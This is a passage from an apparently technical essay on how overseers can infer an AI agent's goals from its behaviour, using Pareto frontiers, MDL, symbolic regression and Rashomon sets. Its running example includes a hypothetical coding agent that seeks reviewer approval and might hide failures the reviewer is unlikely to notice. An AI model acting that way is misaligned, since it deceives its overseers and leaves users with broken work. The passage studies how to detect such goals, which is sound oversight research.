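The training objective provides extra evidence. If training rewarded the label, goals about labels deserve more attention than goals about annoying customers. But training scores an agent on what it does, so any two pairs that produce the same behavior would have earned the same reward. An agent can also learn a goal that differs from the objective, like the agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

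An agent's code can show which goal it has when its actions fit more than one. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice holds a strong hand, Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may trust her cards and want to win his money, or trust his confidence and want to flatter him by losing. In the first program they write for her, she estimates her chance of winning from her cards and calls if it is above half. In the second, she estimates that chance from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below half.

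Anyone who reads the two programs can tell what Alice wants, if the variable for her chance of winning really represents that chance. Programmers usually give variables informative names, but the activations of a neural network have no names, so an overseer would have to work out what they represent before using them to identify a goal.

Armstrong agrees in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that looking inside a system gets around the theorem, because two systems with the same policy can work differently. But deciding which internal parts count as preferences requires a further assumption. A commenter there notes that a person who imagines someone else's thoughts also has a copy of that other person's judgments in their head, and an observer could mistake the copied judgments for the person's own. The same problem arises with language models, which can represent the goals of every character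 they write about.

Simplicity doesn't solve this labeling problem either. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong considers an observer who can see all of an agent's modules and has to label them as beliefs, preferences or action selection. The observer could label almost everything "action selection" and reduce the other two to channels that pass information along. This labeling is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't have to specify where the boundaries are. Adding requirements, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, would exclude some bad labelings.

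In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong quotes a commenter, Veedrac, who objects that the argument about opposites applies to mathematical functions but might not apply to physical agents. A temperature scale can run in either direction without changing which objects are hot. Armstrong replies that saying an agent has certain preferences is an interpretation of the agent, not a fact about the world.

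An overseer doesn't have to settle that dispute to avoid reading a goal without its planner. Engineers can write the same program as maximizing a reward or minimizing a cost, and nobody would think its goal had reversed. The opposite pair likewise misleads only someone who reads the goal alone, so every candidate on a frontier should state both the goal and the planner.

This doesn't help with the agent that handles long messages badly, because there the planner and the goal are both in dispute. But an overseer can also change what the agent has to work with, for example by giving it accurate summaries of long messages. If the agent had been misreading the messages, its work should improve. If it had been avoiding the effort, it might still neglect the customers who sent them. This test still assumes that the summaries don't change the agent's goal or make the work much easier, but that is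 a much weaker assumption than a perfect planner.

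## Computing the frontier and picking a point on it

Once each candidate has a score for fit and a score for simplicity, computing the frontier is easy. Picking a point on it is harder, because the overseer has to decide how much fit to give up for a simpler explanation.

Suppose an overseer watches a coding agent make 100 decisions, each between two options, such as fixing a bug or working around it. The overseer has seven candidate explanations, with scores invented for this example. Complexity is the explanation's length in bits. Misfit, also in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed decisions, so lower is better. "It acts at random" assigns each decision a probability of 50%, so its misfit is one bit per decision, or 100 bits in total. An explanation that assigned every observed decision a probability of 84% would have a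 misfit of about 25 bits.

| | The agent … | Complexity | Misfit | Total | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | acts at random | 5 | 100 | 105 | yes |
| B | wants to make tests pass | 12 | 60 | 72 | yes |
| C | wants to make tests pass with short code | 20 | 55 | 75 | yes |
| D | wants to satisfy the user's request | 30 | 25 | 55 | yes |
| E | wants to save computing cost unless tests fail | 34 | 58 | 92 | no |
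| F | wants the same as D, with five exceptions | 60 | 20 | 80 | yes |
| G | wants the approval of whoever reviews the work | 31 | 26 | 57 | no |

### Dominance

In symbols, as in *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest* (2026), x dominates y if

fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every criterion i, and fᵢ(x) < fᵢ(y) for at least one

Here fᵢ is the score on criterion i, and lower scores are better. D dominates E because it is four bits shorter and fits 33 bits better. It also dominates G, by one bit on each criterion. B is much shorter than E but doesn't dominate it, because E fits two bits better.

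To find the frontier, the overseer can sort the candidates from simplest to most complex and keep each one whose misfit is lower than every earlier candidate's. A, B, C and D each set a new low, at 100, 60, 55 and 25 bits. G and E come next, at 26 and 58 bits, and drop out because D's misfit is lower. F stays because its misfit of 20 bits is a new low. If two candidates are equally complex, the one with the lower misfit goes first, and if they tie on both scores, both stay.

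The argument for dropping E and G is that D beats them no matter how much the overseer values simplicity relative to fit. But G loses so narrowly that a rule for keeping near-ties would bring it back.

### Weighing fit against simplicity

The most common way to pick a single point is to minimize a weighted sum:

misfit + w × complexity

The weight w is the number of bits of misfit the overseer would accept to make the explanation one bit shorter.

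F has 5 fewer bits of misfit than D but is 30 bits longer, so it beats D only if w is below 5/30, or about 0.17. B is 18 bits shorter than D but has 35 more bits of misfit, so it beats D only if w is above 35/18, or about 1.94. D ranks first between those two weights, and B ranks first from 1.94 to about 5.7. Above that, the best explanation is that the agent acts at random.

No weight selects C, although it is on the frontier. C beats B only if w is below 0.625 and beats D only if w is above 3, so for any weight either B or D has a lower total. On a plot of misfit against complexity, C lies above the straight line from B to D. At C's complexity of 20 bits, the line is at a misfit of about 44, while C's misfit is 55.

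*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on choosing among conflicting objectives, uses the standard term *unsupported* for points like C that no weighted sum can select. Unsupported points are common when the options are separate items, such as goals written in words, rather than a continuous range. The number of unsupported points in such problems can grow exponentially with problem size, according to *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025).

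An overseer with a fixed exchange rate would never choose C. But one who could only read explanations of up to 25 bits would choose it over A and B because it fits better. C also raises the possibility that the agent cares about short code, which the overseer might want to check even if D is the better explanation overall.

With a weight of 1, the weighted sum is the total in the table. This is the *two-part description length*, the same kind of total as the support agent's "length plus corrections". The posterior for that agent halved a candidate's weight for every extra bit. This follows from a prior probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus the complexity, because multiplying it by the likelihood gives

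2^(−complexity) × 2^(−misfit) = 2^(−total)

The candidate with the lowest total is therefore the most probable. D's total is 17 bits lower than B's, so D is about 131,000 times as probable as B.

Changing the weight changes the prior. With a weight of 2, each extra bit of complexity divides the prior by four instead of two, and B beats D with a score of 84 to 85, where lower is better. An overseer who reports only D could at least add that D wins for every weight from 0.17 to 1.94, to show readers how much the choice depends on the weight.

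### Exchange rates in statistics

Statisticians often use criteria that fix the exchange rate in advance. The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) and the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) both penalize a model for each number that it fits to the data:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2p

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

L is the likelihood, p is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of observations. Under AIC, each extra parameter must reduce the misfit by at least 1.4 bits. Under BIC, it must reduce the misfit by at least 3.3 bits with 100 observations and 6.6 bits with 10,000. If each of F's five exceptions counts as a parameter, together they must reduce the misfit by at least 7 bits under AIC and 17 bits under BIC with 100 observations. They reduce it by only 5 bits, so D scores better than F on both criteria.

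AIC and BIC are not well suited to goals written in words. "Make tests pass" and "satisfy the user's request" might each have one fitted parameter, for how reliably the agent picks the best action. Both goals would then get the same complexity penalty, and only fit would separate them. The *minimum description length* principle (MDL) also counts the bits needed to write the explanation, so it can favor the shorter goal.

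### Finding points that weighted sums miss

Nobody can list and sort every possible program or equation, so researchers need a way to search for the frontier. A weighted-sum search would miss every unsupported point, even if it were run with many different weights.

The *ε-constraint method*, which *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) traces to work by Haimes and colleagues in 1971, sets a limit on one criterion and minimizes the other:

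minimize misfit, subject to complexity ≤ ε

With a limit of 12 to 19 bits, this method finds B. With 20 to 29 bits it finds C, with 30 to 59 it finds D, and with 60 or more it finds F. Raising the limit step by step therefore recovers the whole frontier, but each limit requires a new search. If several explanations have the same misfit, the overseer also has to look for the shortest one, because otherwise the search may return a longer, dominated one.

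Evolutionary algorithms can approximate the whole frontier in one run. They randomly change and combine a population of candidates and keep the better ones. *NSGA-II*, one of the best known, first keeps candidates that no other member of the population dominates, and breaks ties in favor of those in less crowded parts of the frontier. It could keep C because nothing dominates C, even though C would lose under any weighted sum. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) notes that an evolutionary search with a weighted sum would need about one run for each point the user wants.

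### Symbolic regression

Scientists already use software that returns a frontier of explanations. *Symbolic regression* searches for an equation that fits a dataset, without being told the equation's form. In the 1970s, an early program called BACON rediscovered simple laws of physics from idealized data. Eureqa, a user-friendly tool from around 2009, helped make the method practical for noisy data and showed users the full trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Eureqa later became a closed commercial product and fell out of common use in science, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023). Cranmer released an open-source alternative, PySR, in 2020.

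PySR represents each equation as a tree and, by default, measures its complexity by the number of nodes. For example, x × x + 3.2 has five nodes: the plus, the multiplication, two x's and the constant. The search starts with many separate populations of short random equations. In each population, it repeatedly draws a small random group and usually picks the fittest member. It changes part of a copy of that equation, such as a plus sign to a multiplication sign, and replaces the oldest equation in the population with the result. Occasionally it swaps parts of two equations instead. After many such steps, it simplifies the equations and adjusts their constants to fit the data better. Good equations also move between populations.

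Throughout the search, PySR records the most accurate equation it has found at each level of complexity. Removing any equation that fits no better than a simpler one leaves the frontier of all the equations the search has tried.

During its search, PySR penalizes whichever levels of complexity are already common among its candidate equations. This keeps both short and long equations in the population and helps prevent the search from settling too early on one form. A simpler method would be to discourage long equations with a fixed penalty for each node, which amounts to a weighted sum.

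PySR also suggests one equation from the list. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) describes the setting called "best", which first discards every equation whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest. From the rest, it picks the one with the highest score:

score = (ln previous error − ln error) / (complexity − previous complexity)

"Previous" refers to the next simpler equation on the frontier, so a high score means that the error fell sharply for a small increase in complexity.

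When the rule is applied to the coding agent, with misfit as the error, only D and F fall within the 1.5 limit. D scores 0.079 and F scores 0.007, so the rule picks D. Without the limit, D would only narrowly beat B, which scores 0.073. D's score is this high partly because C, the next simpler candidate, fits badly. If nobody had thought of C, D's score would fall to 0.049, and the rule without the limit would pick B. An overseer who saw only the winner wouldn't know that the result depended on C, which no weighted sum would select.

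### Is the right equation on the list?

Cranmer tested six programs on nine historical laws, such as Kepler's third law and the ideal gas law, with five runs for each. The true law was on PySR's frontier in 35 of 45 runs. PySR found seven of the laws every time and never found Planck's law or the Rydberg formula. The next best program found the true law in 22 runs, though Cranmer notes that PySR's developers are likely to run it more smoothly than other people's software. Cranmer checked the whole frontier because the rules for picking one equation are somewhat arbitrary, so the results don't show how often PySR would have suggested the true law.

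The programs can miss even a simple equation. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a test with 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve. An exhaustive search of every equation up to a set complexity found the true one at 7 nodes. Four of five standard programs, including PySR, missed it, and the fifth found only a longer version with 11 nodes. But exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical, because reaching 10 nodes takes about 200 hours of processor time and the time grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

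In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured whether the true equation was among the candidates and whether a selection rule picked it. They ran five methods, four of them based on language models, once each on 12 problems. For every run, they computed a frontier from the candidates and applied the 1.5 limit and PySR's score.

| | Runs, of 60 |
|---|---|
| True equation selected | 16 |
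| True equation among the candidates but not selected | 7 |
| True equation not among the candidates | 37 |

Showing the whole frontier could therefore have helped in at most 7 of the 44 runs where the rule did not select the true equation. Even there it might have made little difference, because in at least six of the seven the selected equation was the true one plus terms too small to matter. The data had almost no noise, so terms that only corrected for rounding could probably reduce the error enough to push the true equation over the 1.5 limit.

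This suggests that finding more candidates may help an overseer more than showing more of them. But equations have an advantage over goals here, because Peng and colleagues required that removing any term from a true equation would noticeably worsen its fit. In the support desk example, by contrast, the label and the solved problem fit the data equally well.

### Does the rule pick the right one?

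Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, tested selection criteria on a deliberately hard choice between equations. For each of seven known functions, they generated 100 noisy data points and randomly altered the true equation to create a large pool of alternatives that overfitted the noise. They then ranked the pool by each criterion and recorded the true equation's position.

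| Criterion | Average position of the true equation | Best position |
|---|---|---|
| MDL | 5.1 | 2 |
| BIC | 6.0 | 2 |
| AIC | 8.9 | 4 |
| Error on the data alone | 61.7 | 21 |

Penalizing complexity helped a great deal, but no criterion ranked the true equation first. Reporting only the top-ranked equation would have been wrong all seven times, while reporting the top eight by MDL would have included the true equation every time. However, that list ranks equations by total score and is not a frontier, so many of them might be dominated by others on the list. Soltani and colleagues also point out that an earlier comparison on 20 real-world datasets found no reliable criterion.

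Equations on the same frontier can make very different predictions outside the range of the training data. Fall and Gaba (2026), in *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*, ran PySR 100 times on 20 standard problems and tested the equations on inputs beyond that range. They measured accuracy by R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse. In 49 runs, the frontier included both an equation with an R² above 0.5 and one with an R² below −10.

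In one of Fall and Gaba's examples, the true function is a quadratic and the data run from −2 to 2. The equation with the highest PySR score was an exponential with six nodes, which had an R² of 0.82 on the data and −43 between 3 and 5. An equation with ten nodes on the same frontier had an R² of 0.98 on the data and 0.48 between 3 and 5. Fall and Gaba describe the exponential as PySR's default choice, but its error on the data was seven times that of the longer equation, so the 1.5 limit in the "best" setting would have excluded it. The example is therefore better evidence against using the score alone than against the "best" setting.

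The same caution applies to Fall and Gaba's larger comparison on 20 functions designed to produce such cases. PySR's pick had an R² above 0.5 outside the data in 14% of runs, compared with 35% for MDL. They also proposed a rule that prefers equations whose slope and curvature match the data at the edge of their range. Its picks passed the same threshold in 34% of runs on those functions, but on the standard problems the rule and PySR's pick both did so in 60% of runs.

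Desmond thinks scientists should replace the frontier and rules like PySR's score with MDL, which measures fit and complexity in the same unit. Encoding the structure of an equation with k nodes and n distinct symbols takes k log₂ n bits. The equation x × x + 3.2 has five nodes and four distinct symbols, counting the constant as one, so its structure takes 10 bits. The constant's value takes additional bits, depending on its size and on how precisely the data can determine it.

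This avoids choosing a weight by hand but still requires a prior. When Desmond's method searched for the energy function behind the rapid expansion of the early universe, the standard prior favored exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which is unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory. With a prior learned from published theories, the method favored more plausible functions. Desmond accepts that the prior is a subjective choice. An overseer who learned a prior from the goals of past AI systems would also be making a subjective choice, and that prior might penalize a new kind of goal because no earlier system had it.

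MDL can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Desmond describes a search for the law that relates acceleration in galaxies to the gravity of their visible matter. When the researchers converted description lengths into probabilities, the acceleration seemed almost certain to level off at a constant value where that gravity is very weak. But the method gave the same answer on simulated data from a law under which the acceleration keeps falling toward zero. The data covered too narrow a range and were too noisy to reveal the difference, so the preference for short equations decided the result. The same could happen with an AI system if the shortest goal that fits its past behavior makes the wrong prediction about a new situation.

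In practice, scientists often choose from the list themselves. In *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), physicists collected the most accurate equation and PySR's suggestion from each of 25 runs. They preferred simpler equations when accuracy was similar, and broke remaining ties by choosing the equation that looked most like the output of a neural network trained for the same task. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (Behmer, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead used the most accurate equation from each frontier for its main predictions, and the equation at the knee to test how well the equations captured the effect of small changes in the inputs.

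### Knees

A *knee* is a point on the frontier where a small improvement on one criterion would require a large loss on the other. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) describes a common way to find it, which is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the frontier and pick the frontier point farthest from that line. For the coding agent, the line runs from A to F, and the knee is D.

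This method still uses a weight, which the line determines. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) explains that a weighted sum can find the same point if its weights come from the slope of the line. From A to F, misfit falls by 80 bits while complexity rises by 55, so the weight on complexity is 80/55, or about 1.45. Because the knee minimizes a weighted sum, it can never be C.

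The weight also depends on which candidates are at the ends of the frontier. If nobody had thought of F, the frontier would end at D, the line from A to D would give a weight of 3, and the knee would be B. The overseer would conclude that the agent wants to make tests pass instead of satisfying the user's request, because F, a long explanation with five exceptions, was missing from the list.

Another version of the rule picks the candidate closest to an ideal corner, the point with the lowest complexity and the lowest misfit on the list. Here the corner has complexity 5 and misfit 20, and D is closest. But suppose the overseer rewrites the explanations in a language that makes each twice as long.

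| | Distance from the corner | Distance after doubling complexity |
|---|---|---|
| B | 40.6 | 42.4 |
| C | 38.1 | 46.1 |
| D | 25.5 | 50.2 |

B is now the closest, although every explanation still makes the same predictions as before. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) gives a similar example with three criteria, in which tripling the scale of two of them changes which point counts as the center of the frontier.

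Dividing each score by its range on the frontier would prevent this, but the choice would then depend on the ends of the list again. Doubling every complexity doesn't change which point the straight-line version picks, because the line and the points stretch together. A logarithmic scale can move its knee, though it doesn't in this example. An overseer who uses a knee should therefore report which rule and scale produced it, and check whether another reasonable rule or scale would give a different one.

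### Kolmogorov's structure function

In 1974, Andrey Kolmogorov proposed an idealized version of the curve of fit against complexity, the *structure function*:

h(α) = the minimum of log₂ |S| over all sets S that contain the data and have K(S) ≤ α

Here an explanation is a set S of possible records, |S| is the number of records in it, and K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists them. For each limit α on K(S), the function gives the number of bits needed to pick out the actual record from the smallest set that contains it and meets the limit. This applies the ε-constraint method to every possible explanation.

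For the coding agent, a very short program can list all 2¹⁰⁰ possible records of 100 decisions, and identifying the actual record among them then takes 100 bits. A longer program could work out what a goal predicts and list only the records that differ from those predictions in exactly four places. There are about 3.9 million of these, so identifying the actual one takes about 22 bits. A program that contains the whole record leaves 0 bits to specify.

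Rogers's sketch of goal explanations and the overseer's frontier both approximate the structure function's curve. An overseer's frontier can be far above this curve, and there is no general way to measure the gap because no algorithm can compute the structure function for all data.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, prove that almost any downward curve is the structure function of some data. So for some records, the misfit drops sharply when the explanation gets a few bits longer, while for others it falls so steadily that the curve has no knee, even when the list includes every possible explanation.

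## Near-ties that a frontier leaves out

In the coding agent example, the frontier left out candidate G, "wants the approval of whoever reviews the work", because candidate D, "wants to satisfy the user's request", was one bit shorter and fit one bit better. G totals 57 bits and D totals 55, so D is only four times as probable as G, and G has a fifth of their combined probability.

Most of the candidates on the frontier are far less plausible than G. A, B, C and F together have a probability of less than 1 in 100,000, assuming the agent's goal is one of the seven on the list. An overseer who saw only the frontier would see all four but not G, the only serious rival to D.

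G is also the candidate that matters most for safety. An agent that wants to satisfy users would fix a bug properly even if nobody checked the fix, while one that wants approval might hide a failure that its reviewer is unlikely to notice.

D's lead is fragile too. Suppose D and G each give a probability of 96% to the action they predict and 4% to the other one. Each decision that G predicts correctly and D gets wrong would then count log₂(0.96/0.04), or about 4.6 bits, in G's favor, so one more such decision in the record would put G ahead.

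### Rashomon sets and ratios

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, give a formal definition of the Rashomon set, the candidates that do almost as well as the best one:

R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ}

Here F is the class of candidates, L(f) is the loss of candidate f, f̂ is the candidate with the lowest loss, and θ is the tolerance. If the loss is the total description length and the tolerance is five bits, the coding agent's Rashomon set contains D and G.

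In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote about datasets that many different models fit equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same murder. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from data on loan defaults. Seven kinds of models predicted defaults with accuracies between 70% and 74%, but they relied on different information. When the researchers scrambled a variable about the use of revolving credit, one model's loss rose by 23% and another's didn't change.

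*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) sets the tolerance as a percentage instead, keeping every model whose loss is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest. A percentage suits description lengths less well, because it allows more bits as the record grows. D's total is 55 bits, so a tolerance of 5% is 2.75 bits and keeps G. If a longer record raised D's total to 550 bits, 5% would be 27.5 bits and would keep candidates 190 million times less probable than D.

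The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that belongs to the Rashomon set. For a finite class whose members count equally, it is the number of models in the set divided by the number in the class. For a continuous class, it is a ratio of volumes. The coding agent's ratio is 2/7, but we can learn little about the agent from that number. Adding 100 absurd goals to the list would reduce the ratio to 2/107 and leave the choice between D and G as hard as before.

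### Do large sets contain simple models?

Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains simple models as well as complex ones. Their main theorem compares a complex class of models with a simpler class inside it. It assumes that every model in the complex class's Rashomon set is within some distance δ of a simple model, and that the loss changes smoothly, so that similar models have similar losses.

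The proof works by packing the Rashomon set with non-overlapping balls of radius δ. Each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least as many accurate simple models as there are balls, and a larger set has room for more balls.

This helps someone who needs any simple model that works, but it is less useful to an overseer who wants to know which explanation is right. The balls don't overlap, so the simple models inside them differ. A large set may therefore contain several simple explanations, and the overseer can't narrow them to one by simplicity alone.

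The smoothness condition is also doubtful when the candidates are goals. Two agents with almost the same reward function can make opposite choices if one values a label slightly more than a solved problem and the other values it slightly less.

Semenova and colleagues tested the idea by running five common learning methods on 38 datasets. They estimated the Rashomon ratio for each dataset by sampling decision trees, with a tolerance of five percentage points of error. Where the ratio was large, which here meant about 10⁻³⁷ percent, simple and complex methods were within about five points of each other in accuracy, and all of them did nearly as well on new data.

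Another of their theorems treats the simple class as a random sample of the complex one. If there are 100,000 simple models, a ratio of 0.0053% is enough for a 99% chance that the guarantee holds. At the ratios they measured, the same chance would require more than 10³⁹ simple models. The theorem illustrates the idea but probably doesn't explain the experimental results, and Semenova and colleagues call the random sample artificial.

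### Listing every good model

Researchers can list a whole Rashomon set for some simple kinds of models. The best-studied kind is the decision tree, a branching series of questions about a case with a prediction at each endpoint, or leaf. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees with up to four levels of questions, so a program can't check them one at a time.

Xin and colleagues published TreeFARMS, the first method for listing all the near-best decision trees, known as the Rashomon set. It scores a tree by its share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each leaf. As it builds each tree piece by piece, it works out the lowest score that the unfinished tree could reach. If that score is too high for the Rashomon set, it discards every possible completion of the tree.

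On one small dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds, while a method that samples trees from a posterior found 488 different ones in the same time. On data about criminal reoffending, a tolerance of 15% gave about 10¹² trees, too many to hold in memory. An overseer couldn't read 100 million trees, let alone 10¹², so a complete list is useful mainly for searching.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method that produces the trees in order, starting with the best. The method can stop at a chosen tolerance or after a chosen number of trees.

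A newer method, PRAXIS, comes without the guarantee of finding every tree. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, use a fast algorithm to complete the tree after each possible question, and discard the question if the completed tree scores too badly. This can lose a good tree when the fast algorithm misses the best completion. In tests against complete lists, PRAXIS found an average of at least 98% of the trees for every dataset.

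| Dataset | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 472 | 35 seconds | 34 hours | did not finish |
| Diabetes | 33 | 0.8 seconds | 11 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Criminal reoffending | 44 | 0.1 seconds | 7 seconds | 65 seconds |

"Did not finish" means that the method needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB of memory.

These methods need yes-or-no features, so researchers usually replace a number such as age with a few questions, such as "over 40?". In *ArborEnum*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) instead allow a question at every possible threshold. On the churn data, a complete search took about 72 hours and an approximate one took 9 seconds. They found that a search with only a few coarse thresholds can miss many good trees, some important features and some of the disagreement between trees. As they added thresholds, they usually found the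 important features early but took longer to find conflicting predictions. An overseer who stopped a search early might therefore know what the candidates depend on but underestimate how much they disagree.

Additive models give each feature its own score and add up the scores. Researchers approximate their Rashomon sets by sampling weights near the best ones, which Rudin and colleagues say takes minutes for most problems of reasonable size. For linear regression, the simplest case, the set has an exact shape:

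(w − ŵ)ᵀ XᵀX (w − ŵ) ≤ θ

Here ŵ is the list of best weights, w is any other list of weights, X is the table of feature values and the loss is the sum of squared errors. The set of weights that satisfy the inequality is an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions that the data constrain weakly. If two features always have the same value, as the label and the solved problem did for the support agent, the set extends without limit in one direction, because the data determine only the sum of the two weights.

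Nobody can list every good model for a large neural network. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual substitutes, which include retraining from different random starting points, training on resampled data and making small changes to a network's weights. These methods find some good networks but can't show how many they missed. They may miss many, as the 488 trees found out of 100 million suggest.

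Goals written in words have the same problem. An overseer could list every goal that a small, fixed grammar can express, but the list would leave out any goal outside that grammar.

### Policies that behave identically

Most work on Rashomon sets concerns single predictions, such as whether a borrower will default. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) extends the idea to agents that make a series of decisions. It uses a stricter definition, under which two policies belong to the same Rashomon set only if they behave identically but differ internally.

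Their agent drives a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The researchers computed an optimal policy and trained 100 neural networks to copy it, each from a different random start. They then worked out every situation each network could reach and what it would do there, so they could compare the policies exactly instead of sampling test drives.

Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs, but they did not all rely on the same information. For example, some were more sensitive to the fuel level than to the taxi's horizontal position, and for others the reverse was true. Gross and colleagues gave five of these networks more jobs. The table shows each network's chance of finishing.

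| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

An overseer could not have learned which network would fail at seven jobs from any record of the five-job task, however long. When the five networks voted, they completed seven jobs every time but never eight.

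Gross and colleagues conclude that the internal differences showed up once the task changed. They did not test whether a network's ranking of features predicts when it will fail, so the rankings may be largely unrelated to the failures. The longer tasks were also outside the training data, where networks can differ for many reasons. Because all 100 networks copied the same policy, the experiment doesn't show that they had different goals.

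### Sets of explanations written by a language model

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, applies the idea to explanations in words, arguing that any explanation simpler than the thing it explains will be wrong somewhere and that a change in the data can expose the error. Suppose an explanation's error rate is 80 percentage points higher than the true model's on one rare kind of case, but at most 1 point higher overall. If new cases of that kind come to make up a quarter of the data, Li's theorem implies that the explanation's error rate will be at least 19 points higher than the true model's.

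Li's method looks for patterns in tables of data, such as those that predict which bank customers will leave. A language model reads labeled examples and writes rules that explain them. It then predicts new cases from the rules, reviews its mistakes and revises the instructions for writing the rules. Li runs this loop from about 50 differently worded prompts and hides a random fifth of the features in each round, so that the runs produce different explanations. The method then splits the explanations into separate claims and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

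The resulting explanations improved predictions. On the bank data, the method was 92.1% accurate, compared with 90.2% for the winning entry in a public competition. On data about clicks in a live-streaming app, it reached 77.1% with 50 explanations, 75.5% with one, and 71.1% when uninformative text of the same length replaced the explanations. Most of the benefit therefore came from one good explanation, and the other 49 added 1.6 points.

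Li also proves that the method can recover every explanation in the set. But Li assumes that some version of the prompt leads arbitrarily close to each explanation, and this assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. To be in the set, an explanation must also be close to the true one, which Li could check directly only on artificial data.

The majority rule makes the method a poor model for an overseer's report. If the coding agent's goal were to satisfy the user in 80 of 100 explanations and to get the reviewer's approval in the other 20, the summary would mention only the user. That may be sensible for predicting clicks, because a rare claim is often noise. But an overseer would again miss G, even though this time the search had found it.

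### Do sampled sets cover the real range?

Jain and colleagues argue that the models researchers find may not represent the range of acceptable outcomes. In their example, ten people compete for five places, and six are qualified. There are 60 ways to fill the places with four qualified people and one unqualified person. Two equally accurate models might select two of these groups, which gives little idea of the other 58.

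A health care study compared the selections made by sampled models with the full range of equally good selections. The sampled models missed many selections that would have been less discriminatory, and they kept passing over the same people. The study gives three reasons: the sampling methods are limited, decision-makers always pick the people with the lowest predicted risk, and biased data can make some qualified people look risky to every good model.

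Methods that list every good tree remove the sampling problem for small trees, which answers part of this criticism, but they don't help with the other two causes. A defender of Rashomon sets could also reply that nobody knows in advance who is qualified, so the 60 groups are equally good only in hindsight. Someone who picked five of the ten people at random would choose three qualified people on average, not four. A Rashomon set is meant to contain the models that the evidence supports, and it can do so without covering every outcome that would have turned out well.

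That reply is reasonable, but it means that a Rashomon set does not cover everything that could happen. A list of goals has the same limits, because the people who write it may all overlook the same possibilities and because each goal can lead to different behavior under different planners.

### Three ways to show the candidates

An overseer's report could show the strict frontier, the frontier plus near-ties within a tolerance band, or a short list of candidates chosen because they predict different things. To compare these options, suppose someone adds an eighth candidate for the coding agent, H ("wants to do what the user asks"). H is one bit longer than D, fits equally well and makes the same predictions in every situation.

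| Display | Candidates shown |
|---|---|
| Strict frontier | A, B, C, D, F |
| Frontier with a two-bit band | A, B, C, D, F, G, H |
| All totals within five bits of the lowest | D, G, H |
| Short list of two with different predictions | D, G |

The strict frontier leaves out G. It includes B, which is much shorter than D and might be useful as a rough summary but is not a serious rival.

A band around the frontier drops a candidate only if another one beats it by at least the tolerance on both complexity and misfit. A tolerance of two bits brings back G, and a tolerance of five bits also brings back E. But E's total is 37 bits above D's, which makes it about 137 billion times less probable. A band that treats the two criteria separately can therefore include many candidates that are close to the frontier but have almost no chance of being right.

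A band based on the total avoids this problem, but which explanations it includes depends on how the overseer weighs fit against simplicity. If each bit of complexity counted double, the same five-bit tolerance would also include B.

Both kinds of band can fill up with rewordings of the same explanation. H describes the same goal as D, so listing both takes up space and distorts the probabilities. Adding H lowers G from 20% to 14%, with D at 57% and H at 29%. An overseer should group candidates that always make the same predictions and report one probability for the group.

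The overseer builds the short list from the candidates whose totals are within the tolerance, and starts by writing down some situations that are not in the record. For example, the user might ask for a change that no test covers, while the reviewer looks only at test results. D and H predict that the agent will make the change, and G predicts that it may not. The overseer puts the best candidate on the list first, then repeatedly adds the one whose predictions differ most from those of the candidates already there. The overseer stops when the remaining candidates predict nothing new or the list is as long as anyone will read.

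This is probably the best of the three for deciding what to test next, because each entry gives the overseer a reason to run a different test. But it leaves out candidates that differ only in situations nobody thought of. It also favors odd candidates, since a barely plausible goal with strange predictions can displace a more plausible one that differs less from D. Showing each candidate's total next to its predictions would help the overseer notice this.

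### Choosing the tolerance and the class

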